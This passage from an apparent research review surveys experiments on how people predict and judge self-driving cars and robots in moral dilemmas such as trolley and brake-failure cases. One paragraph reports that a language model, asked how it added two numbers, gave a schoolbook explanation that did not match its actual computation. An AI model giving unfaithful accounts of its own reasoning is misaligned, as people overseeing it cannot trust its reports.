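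People may make the same mistake in the brake-failure case. A respondent who wants the car to "use its own judgement" may be assuming that its judgement resembles hers. In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, people who overestimate how closely an AI shares their preferences hand over too many decisions to it.

### Evidence from 2026

All these experiments used models now several generations old. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but think self-projection will persist because people with different preferences will still be predicting the same response. No experiment from 2026 appears to have measured how well people predict the choices of current models. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats how to measure this as also unsettled, because these systems are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly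 act on users' behalf.

The other work from 2026 bears on this question only indirectly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because the systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that small changes in a question's phrasing or format can turn a correct answer into a confident error, in ways that are hard to predict. Both papers are mainly theoretical. In an experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people use an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but this doesn't show that they know when it will fail.

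### Asking the machine

Asking questions worked for couples, and people can question a language model too. But Eyal and colleagues note that even humans, who report their conscious opinions fairly well, are often wrong about the mental processes behind them. So asking someone what she would choose is more reliable than asking why she would choose it.

Asking a machine why it gave an answer can produce a false explanation. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that one set of computations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model's answer was the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That explanation resembles what people write about addition, as Barez and colleagues would expect, but doesn't match what the network did.

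A false account of how a model works can still help people predict it. Anyone who believed the story about carrying the one would correctly expect the answer 95. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict a model, not whether it is faithful to the model's internal workings. A false account fails as a guide when it and the actual computation lead to different answers. The schoolbook account would probably be little help in predicting which sums the model gets wrong, and with a car, people most need to predict the mistakes.

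Models are also poor guides to their own reliability. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a drawing game. Both were overconfident, and the models did not appear to detect their own mistakes. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

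However, Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to make the explanations more informative. They prepared versions in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and analysed only the cases where this wording matched its internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The useful information came from measuring the model's internal confidence, which the wording conveyed in terms people could understand.

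### Predicting a system from its past behaviour

People can also predict a machine from its past behavior rather than from its descriptions of itself. Hase and Bansal's students beat chance after seeing a few examples and no explanations, without knowing the networks' weights. A statistical method can use far more examples. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model to some of a language model's responses and used it to predict others, including responses in subject areas absent from the data used to fit it. More capable language models behaved more coherently across settings, so predicting them accurately took less information about each setting.

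So predicting a system requires relevant observations, but not sharing its viewpoint or understanding how it works inside. People who have only a few observations tend to fill the gaps by assuming the system is like them. Self-driving cars have been observed often in ordinary traffic but rarely when their brakes fail. A respondent who has studied a car's record can therefore be fairly confident that it will brake for a pedestrian, but she has little basis for predicting whom it will hit when it cannot brake, unless engineers have simulated that accident many times.

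## Experiments that compare judgements of humans and machines in the same dilemma

People may have firm views about what a machine ought to do even if they cannot predict what it will do. To measure these views, researchers describe the same dilemma to two groups, with a human deciding in one version and a machine in the other. Hardly any of these experiments ask people to empathize with the machine, but they suggest how such a request might change people's answers. If the request leads a respondent to think of a self-driving car as she would think of a human driver, her judgement of the car should move towards her judgement of the driver, or barely change if she already judges the two alike.

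This inference holds only if the request makes the car seem more like a person. In Ikeda's study, people who wrote as if they were a robot did not attribute significantly more mind to robots than other participants did. A respondent might also picture the car as cold and calculating, and then judge it less as they would judge a human driver than before.

### Norms and blame in the mine-train dilemma

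*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to make this comparison. In its story, which Chen and Xie later borrowed, either a repairman or a repair robot can divert a runaway mine train, which would save four miners and kill one. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner. They also blamed the robot more than the repairman for failing to do so.

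These results involve two kinds of judgement. A *norm judgement* is about what someone may or should do, and people can make it before anything has happened. People make a *blame judgement* after a decision, when they also consider the decision-maker's reasons and whether a different choice was possible. Anyone who answers "What should the car do?" is making a norm judgement, which is also the kind a programmer needs.

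In later experiments, the difference in blame has replicated more consistently than the difference in norms. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared Japan with the United States. In the first experiment, 503 people in Japan read the mine-train story. The second gave students in Japan and online participants in the United States a harder case, in which the repairman or robot has to open a chute to stop the train, and a worker falls through it to his death. Participants said whether the sacrifice was permissible, read what the repairman or robot had decided, and then rated how much blame the decision deserved. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It also includes results that Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* from one of the 2015 experiments.

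| Participants | Decision | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Sacrificed one | 60 | 40 |
| United States, 2015 | Did nothing | 12 | 29 |
| Japan, switch | Sacrificed one | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Japan, switch | Did nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan and United States, chute | Sacrificed one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Japan and United States, chute | Did nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

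In the two newer experiments, people blamed the human and the robot about equally for killing one miner, but blamed the robot eight or nine points more than the human for letting four die. This gap was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and was not statistically significant among the US participants in the chute experiment. In both countries, the gap was almost 17 points among participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that nobody had opened it.

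The norm judgements differed less consistently. In the chute experiment, 54.8% of US participants thought the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 56.8% for the human. In Japan, the figures were 50.6% and 39.7%. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a gap in Japan. They reasoned that people there tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, which makes them reluctant to sacrifice anyone, and that this does not apply to robots. If an empathy request made people judge the robot exactly as they judge the human, the figure for the robot would barely change in the US and would fall by about 11 points in Japan.

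Malle and colleagues published thirteen studies of such dilemmas in 2025. According to Chen and Xie's summary, people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame humans less than robots for choosing not to act. Asking people to empathize with the car might therefore have little effect on what they think it should do, but make them more forgiving if it stayed on course.

### How much the result depends on method

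Some participants refuse to judge the robot, writing that it is just a machine or that its designers are responsible. In the chute experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the American participants who read about the robot did this. Komatsu and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Nobody would refuse to judge a repairman on these grounds, so the exclusions affect only the robot group and could create a difference between the groups. However, Malle and Scheutz ran similar experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* and found much the same pattern of blame when they included such participants.

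These refusals were much rarer when participants explained their norm judgements (4.6%) than their blame ratings (18.2%). Most people apparently think it makes sense to ask what a robot is allowed to do, even if they doubt that it can deserve blame.

The wording of the story can also affect whether people blame a robot and a human differently. In one experiment by Malle and Scheutz, the difference in blame appeared when the text said that the robot or repairman decided to "switch the train onto the side rail". It disappeared when the text said "direct the train toward the single miner", a phrase that draws attention to the victim.

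Scheutz and Malle changed the dilemma so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between judgements of a human and a robot.

Each participant then judged the same decision by the other agent, and the order affected their judgements. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought it wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people come to see inaction as "passive machine behavior" and expect better of a human. The groups were small, but the result suggests that thinking about a machine can change how people judge humans, as well as the reverse.

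Other researchers have found a difference in the opposite direction. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants thought it less permissible for an AI than for a human to divert a trolley, and blamed the AI more for doing so. They judged the AI and the human alike when the sacrifice involved pushing someone off a footbridge.

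### Do people empathize with the human's hard choice?

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people may blame the repairman less for not acting because they can easily simulate his decision. They can imagine standing at the switch, unable to send a train into a man who hasn't heard it coming, and this helps them justify his inaction. They cannot easily do the same for a robot, so they hold it to the norm without making allowances. If this explanation is correct, empathizing with the car could lead people to make the same allowances for it.

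This explanation does not easily account for how people judge a repairman who diverts the train. He faces the same hard choice as one who does not, yet participants in the two newer experiments blamed him about as much as the robot. Perhaps people sympathize more readily with reluctance to kill than with willingness to kill. The explanation could still hold in that case, but people would be responding to a particular feeling and not to the difficulty of the choice.

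If people excuse robots less because robots seem to lack that feeling, then people who attribute more feeling to robots should excuse them more. Komatsu and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, whether robots can feel fear, pain and joy. The average was 3.45 in Japan and 2.17 in the United States, but the extra blame for a robot that did nothing was, if anything, larger in Japan (0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.24). This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two samples differed in age and in other ways.

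The difference also appears when the robot only gives advice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports that participants blamed robot advisers more than human advisers for recommending inaction, with average ratings of 5.3 and 3.4. The evidence of a difference was inconclusive for advisers who recommended acting. Advisers do not have to pull the switch themselves, so it is less clear what hardship people would be sympathizing with, although giving such advice may also be hard.

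Judgements in a military version of the dilemma are harder to explain by empathy. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz told participants that a missile strike could stop terrorists about to carry out a suicide bombing, but might kill a child. Military and legal commanders had approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launched or cancelled it. In the two follow-up studies, 80 to 83% of participants said that the strike should go ahead, whichever agent was deciding.

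Participants blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike, even though a pilot who cannot bring himself to kill a child seems easy to sympathize with. They blamed him somewhat less than the machines for launching it. Malle and colleagues think that people accept different justifications for the two because they see the pilot as part of a chain of command and the machine as more independent. In their view, the pilot's place in that chain excuses him for following an approved order and counts against him if he defies it.

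The researchers tested this by changing the pilot's position. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the difference fell to 8.5 points, as the explanation predicts, though the change was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). The first study also had a serious problem, because the researchers excluded the 51% of participants reading about the drone who denied that it could be a moral agent.

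Both explanations can be right, because imagining someone's position is one way to notice what would justify their choice. But they have different implications for asking people to empathize with a car. If people make allowances because they share someone's dread, asking them to imagine the car's feelings might lead them to judge it more leniently. Telling them who had authorised the car's decisions would be more relevant if they make allowances because of someone's duties and orders.

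Of these experiments, only the thirteen studies from 2025 included a request to empathize. The researchers varied, among other things, whether they encouraged participants to do so. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people appreciate the impossible decision a human faces but don't appreciate it when a robot faces it, though they describe their evidence for this as mixed. The difference in blame is therefore better established than the reason for it.

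### The people who programmed the robot

People can judge a robot's designers as well as the robot or a human in the same dilemma. Chen and Xie had three groups judge the robot or its engineers, and a fourth judge a repairman at the switch. The table gives the full results.

| Who decides | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
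| Robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers, programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed significantly on both questions (p = .034 for permissibility and p = .006 for "should"), but the repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly from each other on either. On permissibility, the programmed robot scored significantly lower than both the plain robot (p = .029) and the repairman (p = .027). The difference between the engineers and the plain robot fell just short of significance (p = .053), and the difference between the engineers and the repairman was borderline (p = .050).

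On the "should" question, the programmed robot and the engineers both scored significantly lower than the plain robot (p = .008 and p = .001), but neither differed significantly from the repairman. The results therefore don't clearly show that people demand different things of engineers and of a human at the switch. Chen and Xie report ten comparisons, and only the one between the engineers and the plain robot on "should" would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

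The apparent lack of a difference between the repairman and the robot is also uncertain. The robot's "should" figure was 5.6 points higher, but with about 250 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower to 13 points higher. A small effect of treating the robot as a person could easily lie within that range.

Participants also explained their answers, and Chen and Xie had a language model sort the explanations by theme. Of those who read about the repairman, 14.2% objected that diverting the train would be active killing, compared with 12.0% of those who judged the engineers and 7.2% in the two groups that judged the robot. The objection that robots cannot be moral agents was most common when the story mentioned the robot's programming (12.4%). Participants who knew more about AI did not answer the main questions differently.

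These explanations suggest that asking people to empathize with the car could affect their answers in two opposite ways. By presenting the car as someone who acts, the request might lead more people to think of swerving as killing, and so to oppose the sacrifice. It might also distract them from the engineers, which would increase support for the sacrifice, since support was higher when the story did not mention programming. Chen and Xie treat the analysis of the explanations as exploratory and did not test either possibility.

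### Value forks

Markus Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Graz, uses the term *value fork* for a case in which people want a machine to act on different values from a human in the same situation. The abstract of his talk, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar* (2025), gives the example of someone who wants a human to respect a prohibition on killing but wants an AI to do whatever produces the most good overall. Kneer says his experiments show that ordinary people think machines should follow different values in some cases. Whether machines really should is a separate question in the abstract.

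According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that when scarce resources are being allocated, people more often said that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. Giving it to the patient who would live longer with it produces more benefit, while drawing lots treats the two equally. If the finding applied to this case, people would be readier to accept a doctor giving the kidney to the patient who would live longer than an AI doing so.

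This goes against the common idea that people want machines to be utilitarian. It also means that treating a machine as a person would lower support for the utilitarian choice in the Japanese chute experiment but raise it when resources are scarce.

Kneer and Viehoff also observe that forks are unlikely in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people favour the utilitarian option for everyone. The chute experiment partly fits this, since opinion was almost evenly divided and a fork appeared in Japan but not in the United States. The brake-failure case, with five lives against one, may therefore be a poor place to look for a fork. A question about one elderly passenger and one child would probably divide people more.

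Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu that suggests another possible difference between judgements of humans and robots. When saving several people required using a victim as an instrument, fewer participants thought that a human should sacrifice the victim than thought that a robot should. Scheutz and Malle found no difference in their version of this dilemma, but they asked whether a decision was wrong after it had been made. People may want a robot to sacrifice the victim without condemning a human who does so.

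### Making the machine more human-like

Another way to estimate the effect of empathy is to make a machine seem more human and see how judgements change. Malle and Scheutz did this by showing different drawings beside the same description of a robot. Some participants saw a mechanical-looking robot, and others saw a humanoid one. Further groups saw the repairman or an AI without a robot body.

In the first experiment, participants who read the neutrally worded story blamed the repairman much more for diverting the train (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31.4) than for diverting the train (24.0). They blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, which resembled the pattern for the repairman. A drawing thus seemed to be enough to make people judge a robot by the standard they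 applied to a human.

The evidence for this is weaker than the description suggests. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11), and a second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the difference between the human and the mechanical robot. The pattern returned in the third experiment, but the difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot in the pictures was only marginally significant (p = .08). In the first and third experiments, people also blamed the AI in the same pattern as the human, although it had no body, so a human shape cannot be the whole explanation. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an AI and rely on general ideas of right and wrong instead.

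In the text-only experiments, participants have to imagine the machine for themselves. Komatsu and colleagues afterwards showed participants six drawings and asked which robot they had been imagining. All of the Japanese participants and 90.3% of the Americans chose one, and the Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often. Respondents asked to imagine "the car's system" may also picture quite different things.

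A human appearance could matter because it makes people see more ability to plan in the machine, or more ability to feel. César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines across many scenarios in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Chen and Xie cite, separately varied how capable of planning and of feeling a machine seemed. When participants thought a machine was more capable of planning and acting, they judged it more as they would judge a human, giving more weight to intentions. Making it seem more capable of feeling had no such effect.

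If this is right, the content of an empathy request matters. "Consider what the car is trying to do" draws attention to agency, which moved judgements towards the human standard, whereas "Imagine what the car is feeling" draws attention to experience, which did not. The request to consider the car's aims might therefore affect moral judgements more, even though it is less about empathy in the everyday sense.

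Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study in which a person or one of several robots faced a trolley-like dilemma. Participants considered the choices of humanoid robots, including a strongly human-looking one called iClooney, less ethically sound than the same choices by a human or an ordinary-looking robot. The researchers linked this to the *uncanny valley*, the unease many people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human.

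A follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, found that the effect depends on the decision. Participants condemned utilitarian choices less when a human or a robot that wasn't creepy made them than when a creepy robot did. But when a robot did nothing or followed a moral rule, they approved most if it was creepy. Perhaps they are relieved when an unsettling machine leaves people alone. Making a machine look more human does not steadily bring judgements of it closer to judgements of people.

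Descriptions of a robot can affect people's judgements even without a picture. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments comparing good and bad consequences of a robot's actions. When the story described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, though they did not think it had acted more intentionally. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave robots different backstories before describing their misdeeds. Participants thought the robots with emotional backstories had more moral knowledge.

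Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore lead people to expect more of it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that participants who read about real cases, such as software that gave photographs racist labels, blamed the AI more when they thought its mind was more human-like. In some versions, the researcher had given the AI a name, an age and hobbies. An empathy request might likewise make people harsher towards the machine, whereas the explanation based on hard choices predicts more lenience. The two predictions may apply to different cases, because people can sympathize with the difficult choice that a car with failed brakes has to make, but software that labels people in a racist way faces no such choice.

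Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that human-like behaviour, among other factors, leads people to see machines as moral agents. They note that few of the studies measured this perception directly, because a suitable measure is recent. Most used indirect signs such as blame. Lower blame is hard to interpret, since someone can blame a machine less because they deny that it is a moral agent or because they sympathize with it.

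### Medical decisions, harmful outcomes and shared blame

Sacrificial dilemmas are unusual, and people react differently to machines in other situations. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about ending a patient's life. According to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, people found such decisions less acceptable from an AI than from a human doctor. The difference depended on how automated the decision was and how much autonomy the patient had. It arose partly because participants believed the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself.

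Imagining an AI system's point of view does not show whether beliefs about it are true. Someone who comes to trust the system after being asked to empathize with it, without learning anything about its competence, has changed her judgement for a poor reason.

Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because machines lack a complete mind. An empathy request that made the car seem to have more of a mind could reduce this aversion. Respondents might then be more willing to let the car decide, without changing their view of what it should decide. Asking them only whether the car should swerve would not reveal this change.

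*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared a person, a company and a robot, varying whether they knew about a risk of harm and whether the harm occurred. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the person in most conditions. They also tended to blame the robot less when the outcome was worse, although people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. This fits poorly with Hidalgo's conclusion that people judge machines by their outcomes, and it differs from the mine-train results, in which participants blamed the robot more for letting four people die.

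In the first two studies of *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a person or an autonomous machine. In the third, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less. So if a request to empathize makes a respondent more forgiving of the car, the respondent may blame someone else instead, such as the engineers who tested its brakes or the pedestrians on the crossing.

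## Experiments that change whose viewpoint people take in vehicle dilemmas

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people about a case much like the brake failure. A self-driving car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can spare them only by swerving into a barrier, which would kill its one passenger. Of 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger. Yet people preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers. The researchers called this a social dilemma because people know that everyone would be safer if all cars minimized deaths, but each buyer has a strong reason to want an exception for their own car. They warned that a law against such exceptions could put people off self-driving cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

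Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that participants had access only to the passenger's viewpoint. Nobody took a pedestrian's viewpoint for comparison, so we can't tell from the figures how much the viewpoint contributed. Later experiments varied the viewpoint and then asked what the car should do, which comes closer to testing whether asking people to empathize biases their judgements about a machine's decision. But these experiments used the viewpoints of passengers, pedestrians and observers, and none asked anyone to take the viewpoint of the car itself.

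### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used pictures based on the Moral Machine. The researchers told participants to imagine being the car's passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants then clicked on the outcome they thought it right to program into the car. In five of the studies, some participants had about five seconds to answer and others had thirty or more, because people in a hurry tend to rely on emotion and simple rules.

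The table shows how often participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in two of the studies. The first was an online study with one passenger and one pedestrian. The second was a laboratory study in Denmark that varied the number of people at risk.

| Viewpoint | Online, hurried | Online, unhurried | Laboratory, hurried | Laboratory, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 43.1% |
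| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 57.9% |

In the online study, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 1.64 times as high from the passenger's viewpoint as from the pedestrian's (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.65). People leaned towards protecting whoever they imagined being, though most who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. Time pressure had a larger effect than viewpoint, but the researchers excluded a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly or too quickly, which makes the effect of time pressure less certain.

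Across the six online studies, Frank and colleagues found a modest difference between the passenger and pedestrian viewpoints (pooled effect 0.21, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.34). The difference was not significant among people who had time to think.

In the laboratory, 128 people each judged 28 dilemmas from all three viewpoints, and the odds ratio rose to 2.87. These participants knew they were switching viewpoints, so some may have changed their answers because the researchers seemed to expect it. The reported confidence interval (2.57 to 3.21) is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat 10,752 decisions by 128 people as independent.

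The observers are the closest these studies have to a neutral group, but they too were asked to imagine a viewpoint. Across the online studies, they answered almost exactly like people who imagined being the passenger. Frank and colleagues suggest that this is because most participants often travel by car. If so, people may already have been thinking like passengers, and the instruction to imagine being one may have changed little.

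Viewpoint had less effect in virtual reality. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) placed 184 German speakers on a virtual street as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants watched a self-driving car or a human driver veer towards one group of people and then towards another, and chose the more acceptable action.

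Viewpoint significantly changed these choices only when a car carrying two people had to either hit two pedestrians or head for a cliff edge. Compared with passengers, observers had 5.3 times the odds of preferring the cliff, and pedestrians had 3.6 times the odds. When a parked van replaced the cliff, almost everyone preferred that the car hit the van, presumably because the car's occupants might survive.

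In another scenario, the car had to hit either a group with children or a larger group of adults. Some participants saw the street as a pedestrian in one of these groups, and they did not significantly favour their own group. Seeing it as an uninvolved observer did not significantly change people's choices either, but among those who chose to endanger the adults, observers were less confident than pedestrians, averaging 36 out of 100 against 56 to 59.

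Kallioinen and colleagues showed 368 people online simple animations of a car with one to four pedestrians in its path. In the version where swerving would endanger the car's occupant, participants judged a self-driving car in mostly the same way from every viewpoint. They found swerving significantly more acceptable when there were two pedestrians instead of one. Judgements of a human driver varied more with viewpoint. People who saw the scene as a pedestrian tended to want the driver to swerve even for one pedestrian, while observers did not clearly favour swerving until there were four.

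Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had identified with "the car" or "the pedestrians", where "the car" meant the person inside it. None of these experiments came closer to offering participants the car's own viewpoint.

### The Düsseldorf experiments

The most consistent evidence comes from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments with 1,390 people in total. Participants saw sketches of a road from above and were reminded that they were a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The groups differed only in this viewpoint. All participants were asked how the car should act in their opinion, and they had 15 seconds to choose whom it should sacrifice.

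In Experiments 1a and 1b, one passenger faced one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Experiments 2a and 2b reversed this, with one pedestrian and up to ten passengers. The table gives the size of the difference between each pair of viewpoints as *w*, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

| Experiment | Participants | Passenger and pedestrian | Observer and pedestrian | Observer and passenger |
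|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 325 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1b | 365 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 2a | 312 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2b | 388 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In every experiment, people who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people who imagined being a passenger were the least willing. The tests treat each person's 15 or 16 answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But the same pattern appeared in four separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

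The number of lives at stake also affected judgements from every viewpoint. Most people who imagined being the passenger would sacrifice themselves to save several pedestrians. Support for sacrificing the pedestrian grew with the number of passengers, even among people who imagined being that pedestrian. That support conflicts with the guidelines of a German government ethics commission, under which those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The two viewpoints still differed at ten lives against one, so concern for the greater number reduced the effect of viewpoint but did not remove it.

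Some participants may have offered to sacrifice themselves only because it sounded noble. Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, tested this with a method that hides individual answers. All participants imagined being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group said directly whether they agreed that the car should protect them and sacrifice the five. The other participants saw that statement paired with one about their month of birth, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

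Suppose that a share *p* of people were born in the months named, and a share π want the car to protect them. The share λ who answer "both or neither" should then be:

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

Birth statistics supply *p*, so researchers can work out π without knowing what any individual thinks:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

For example, if a sixth of people were born in November or December and 40% want protection, about 57% should answer "both or neither". Mayer estimated that 40.1% wanted protection when their answers were hidden, and 41.0% said so when asked directly. So the wish to look good doesn't seem to explain why about 60% chose to die for the five passengers.

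### Self-interest and attention

The instruction "You are the passenger" could change a judgement in at least two ways. Respondents may picture themselves as a possible victim and, out of self-interest, favour the outcome in which they survive. By drawing attention to the passenger, the instruction may also make the passenger's fate more vivid, which would give it more weight even if the passenger were someone else. The experiments with three viewpoints can't separate these explanations, because the fate made vivid was always the respondent's own.

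The Düsseldorf observers' answers weakly support self-interest as an explanation. When five or ten pedestrians were at risk, observers answered much like pedestrians, and in Experiment 2b they answered like passengers when there were two or more passengers. In these cases, the people who disagreed with the observers were those whose own death would save the larger group.

Some results from Kallioinen and colleagues are harder to explain by self-interest. In one version of the online study, a human driver could swerve away from the pedestrians ahead and hit one pedestrian at the side. Participants who imagined standing in the driver's path found swerving clearly more acceptable only when at least three people were at risk there, whereas two were enough for participants who took the other viewpoints. Self-interest should have made the first group accept swerving more readily, since swerving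 would have saved the people in the driver's path.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to make the passenger a stranger instead of the respondent. Martin and colleagues did this with 300 people, in a dilemma with one passenger and ten pedestrians. Some read that they were the passenger, and others read that the passenger was someone called Sam. Participants rated how morally appropriate it would be to program a car to swerve and to program one to stay on course. They also divided a budget of £50,000 between the two cars.

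Participants rated swerving about 1.2 points above staying on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference between those who read about themselves and those who read about Sam. But people who read about Sam budgeted £10,640 more for the car that swerves, while people who read about themselves budgeted £10,040 less for it. Anyone who bought the car would presumably ride in it, whichever story they had read, so both groups had the same real interests. The groups differed in whether the story made them picture themselves as the victim.

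This suggests that self-interest affects what people would buy more than what they think is right, which fits the contrast Bonnefon and his colleagues found in 2016. But self-interest can also affect moral ratings. When a family member was also in the car and twenty pedestrians were on the road, participants rated staying on course 1.2 points above swerving.

Attention is easier to study when the scenario doesn't put the respondent in danger. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, Jenkins (2019) asked 220 people to read about someone who suffers terrible injuries in an accident. Half imagined what the victim would see, hear and feel, which is close to an imagine-other instruction. The rest imagined watching from above. Everyone then rated whether it would be better for the victim to die at once (1) or be rescued and go on suffering (7).

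On average, those who imagined the accident from close up reported more empathy (5.15 out of 7 against 4.79) but were less inclined to want the victim rescued (3.90 against 4.51). Both differences were about 0.3 standard deviations. Imagining the victim's experience seems to have drawn attention to the pain, which death would end. In a further experiment, participants favoured rescue more when the victim had lost consciousness (4.74 against 3.82), which supports this explanation.

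Self-interest cannot easily explain these results, since the participants stood to lose nothing. The results suggest that attention alone can change a judgement about life and death, and that the change depends on which part of the imagined person's situation becomes vivid, so it need not favour that person's survival. However, the main difference was only just significant (p = .033), and Jenkins had no group without instructions, so the distant viewpoint may have produced some of that difference. No machine was involved, and most vehicle dilemmas describe quick deaths, in which there is little suffering to imagine.

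Frank and colleagues moved the passenger of a fully self-driving car from the front seat to the back. Among people who imagined being the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9%, and across all viewpoints the odds of that choice more than doubled. Neither self-interest nor vividness seems to explain the change, because the passenger had no control in either seat and would die in the same way. The researchers suggest that people hold someone in the "driver's" seat more responsible, even in a car that drives itself. Asking respondents to imagine being the car might weaken this mistake by reminding them that the car is driving.

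### Equal odds of being anyone

If imagining one person's position makes people partial to that person, one remedy is to have them consider every position. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi proposed versions of this idea, in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will turn out to be, so they can't design it to favour themselves. Rawls called this the *veil of ignorance*.

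Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned the veil into a task for ordinary respondents, which Martin and colleagues describe in their paper. In one case, swerving kills one of ten people and staying on course kills nine. Participants learned that they had an equal chance of being each of the ten, and answered from a purely self-interested point of view. With *m* people in the car and *n* on the road, the calculation is:

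- If the car swerves, the chance of dying is *m*/(*m* + *n*).
- If it stays on course, the chance of dying is *n*/(*m* + *n*).

Behind a veil of ignorance, a person has an equal chance of being anyone in the dilemma, so even a selfish person prefers whichever option kills fewer people. Most participants chose to swerve, and they tended to give matching answers when they later judged a case morally.

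Martin and colleagues object that the odds are unequal because swerving carries a much smaller risk of death, so people might choose it out of caution rather than concern for the greater number. This is a fair point about motives, but respondents have an equal chance of being each person. The risks differ because one option kills more people, and the veil should make respondents notice that.

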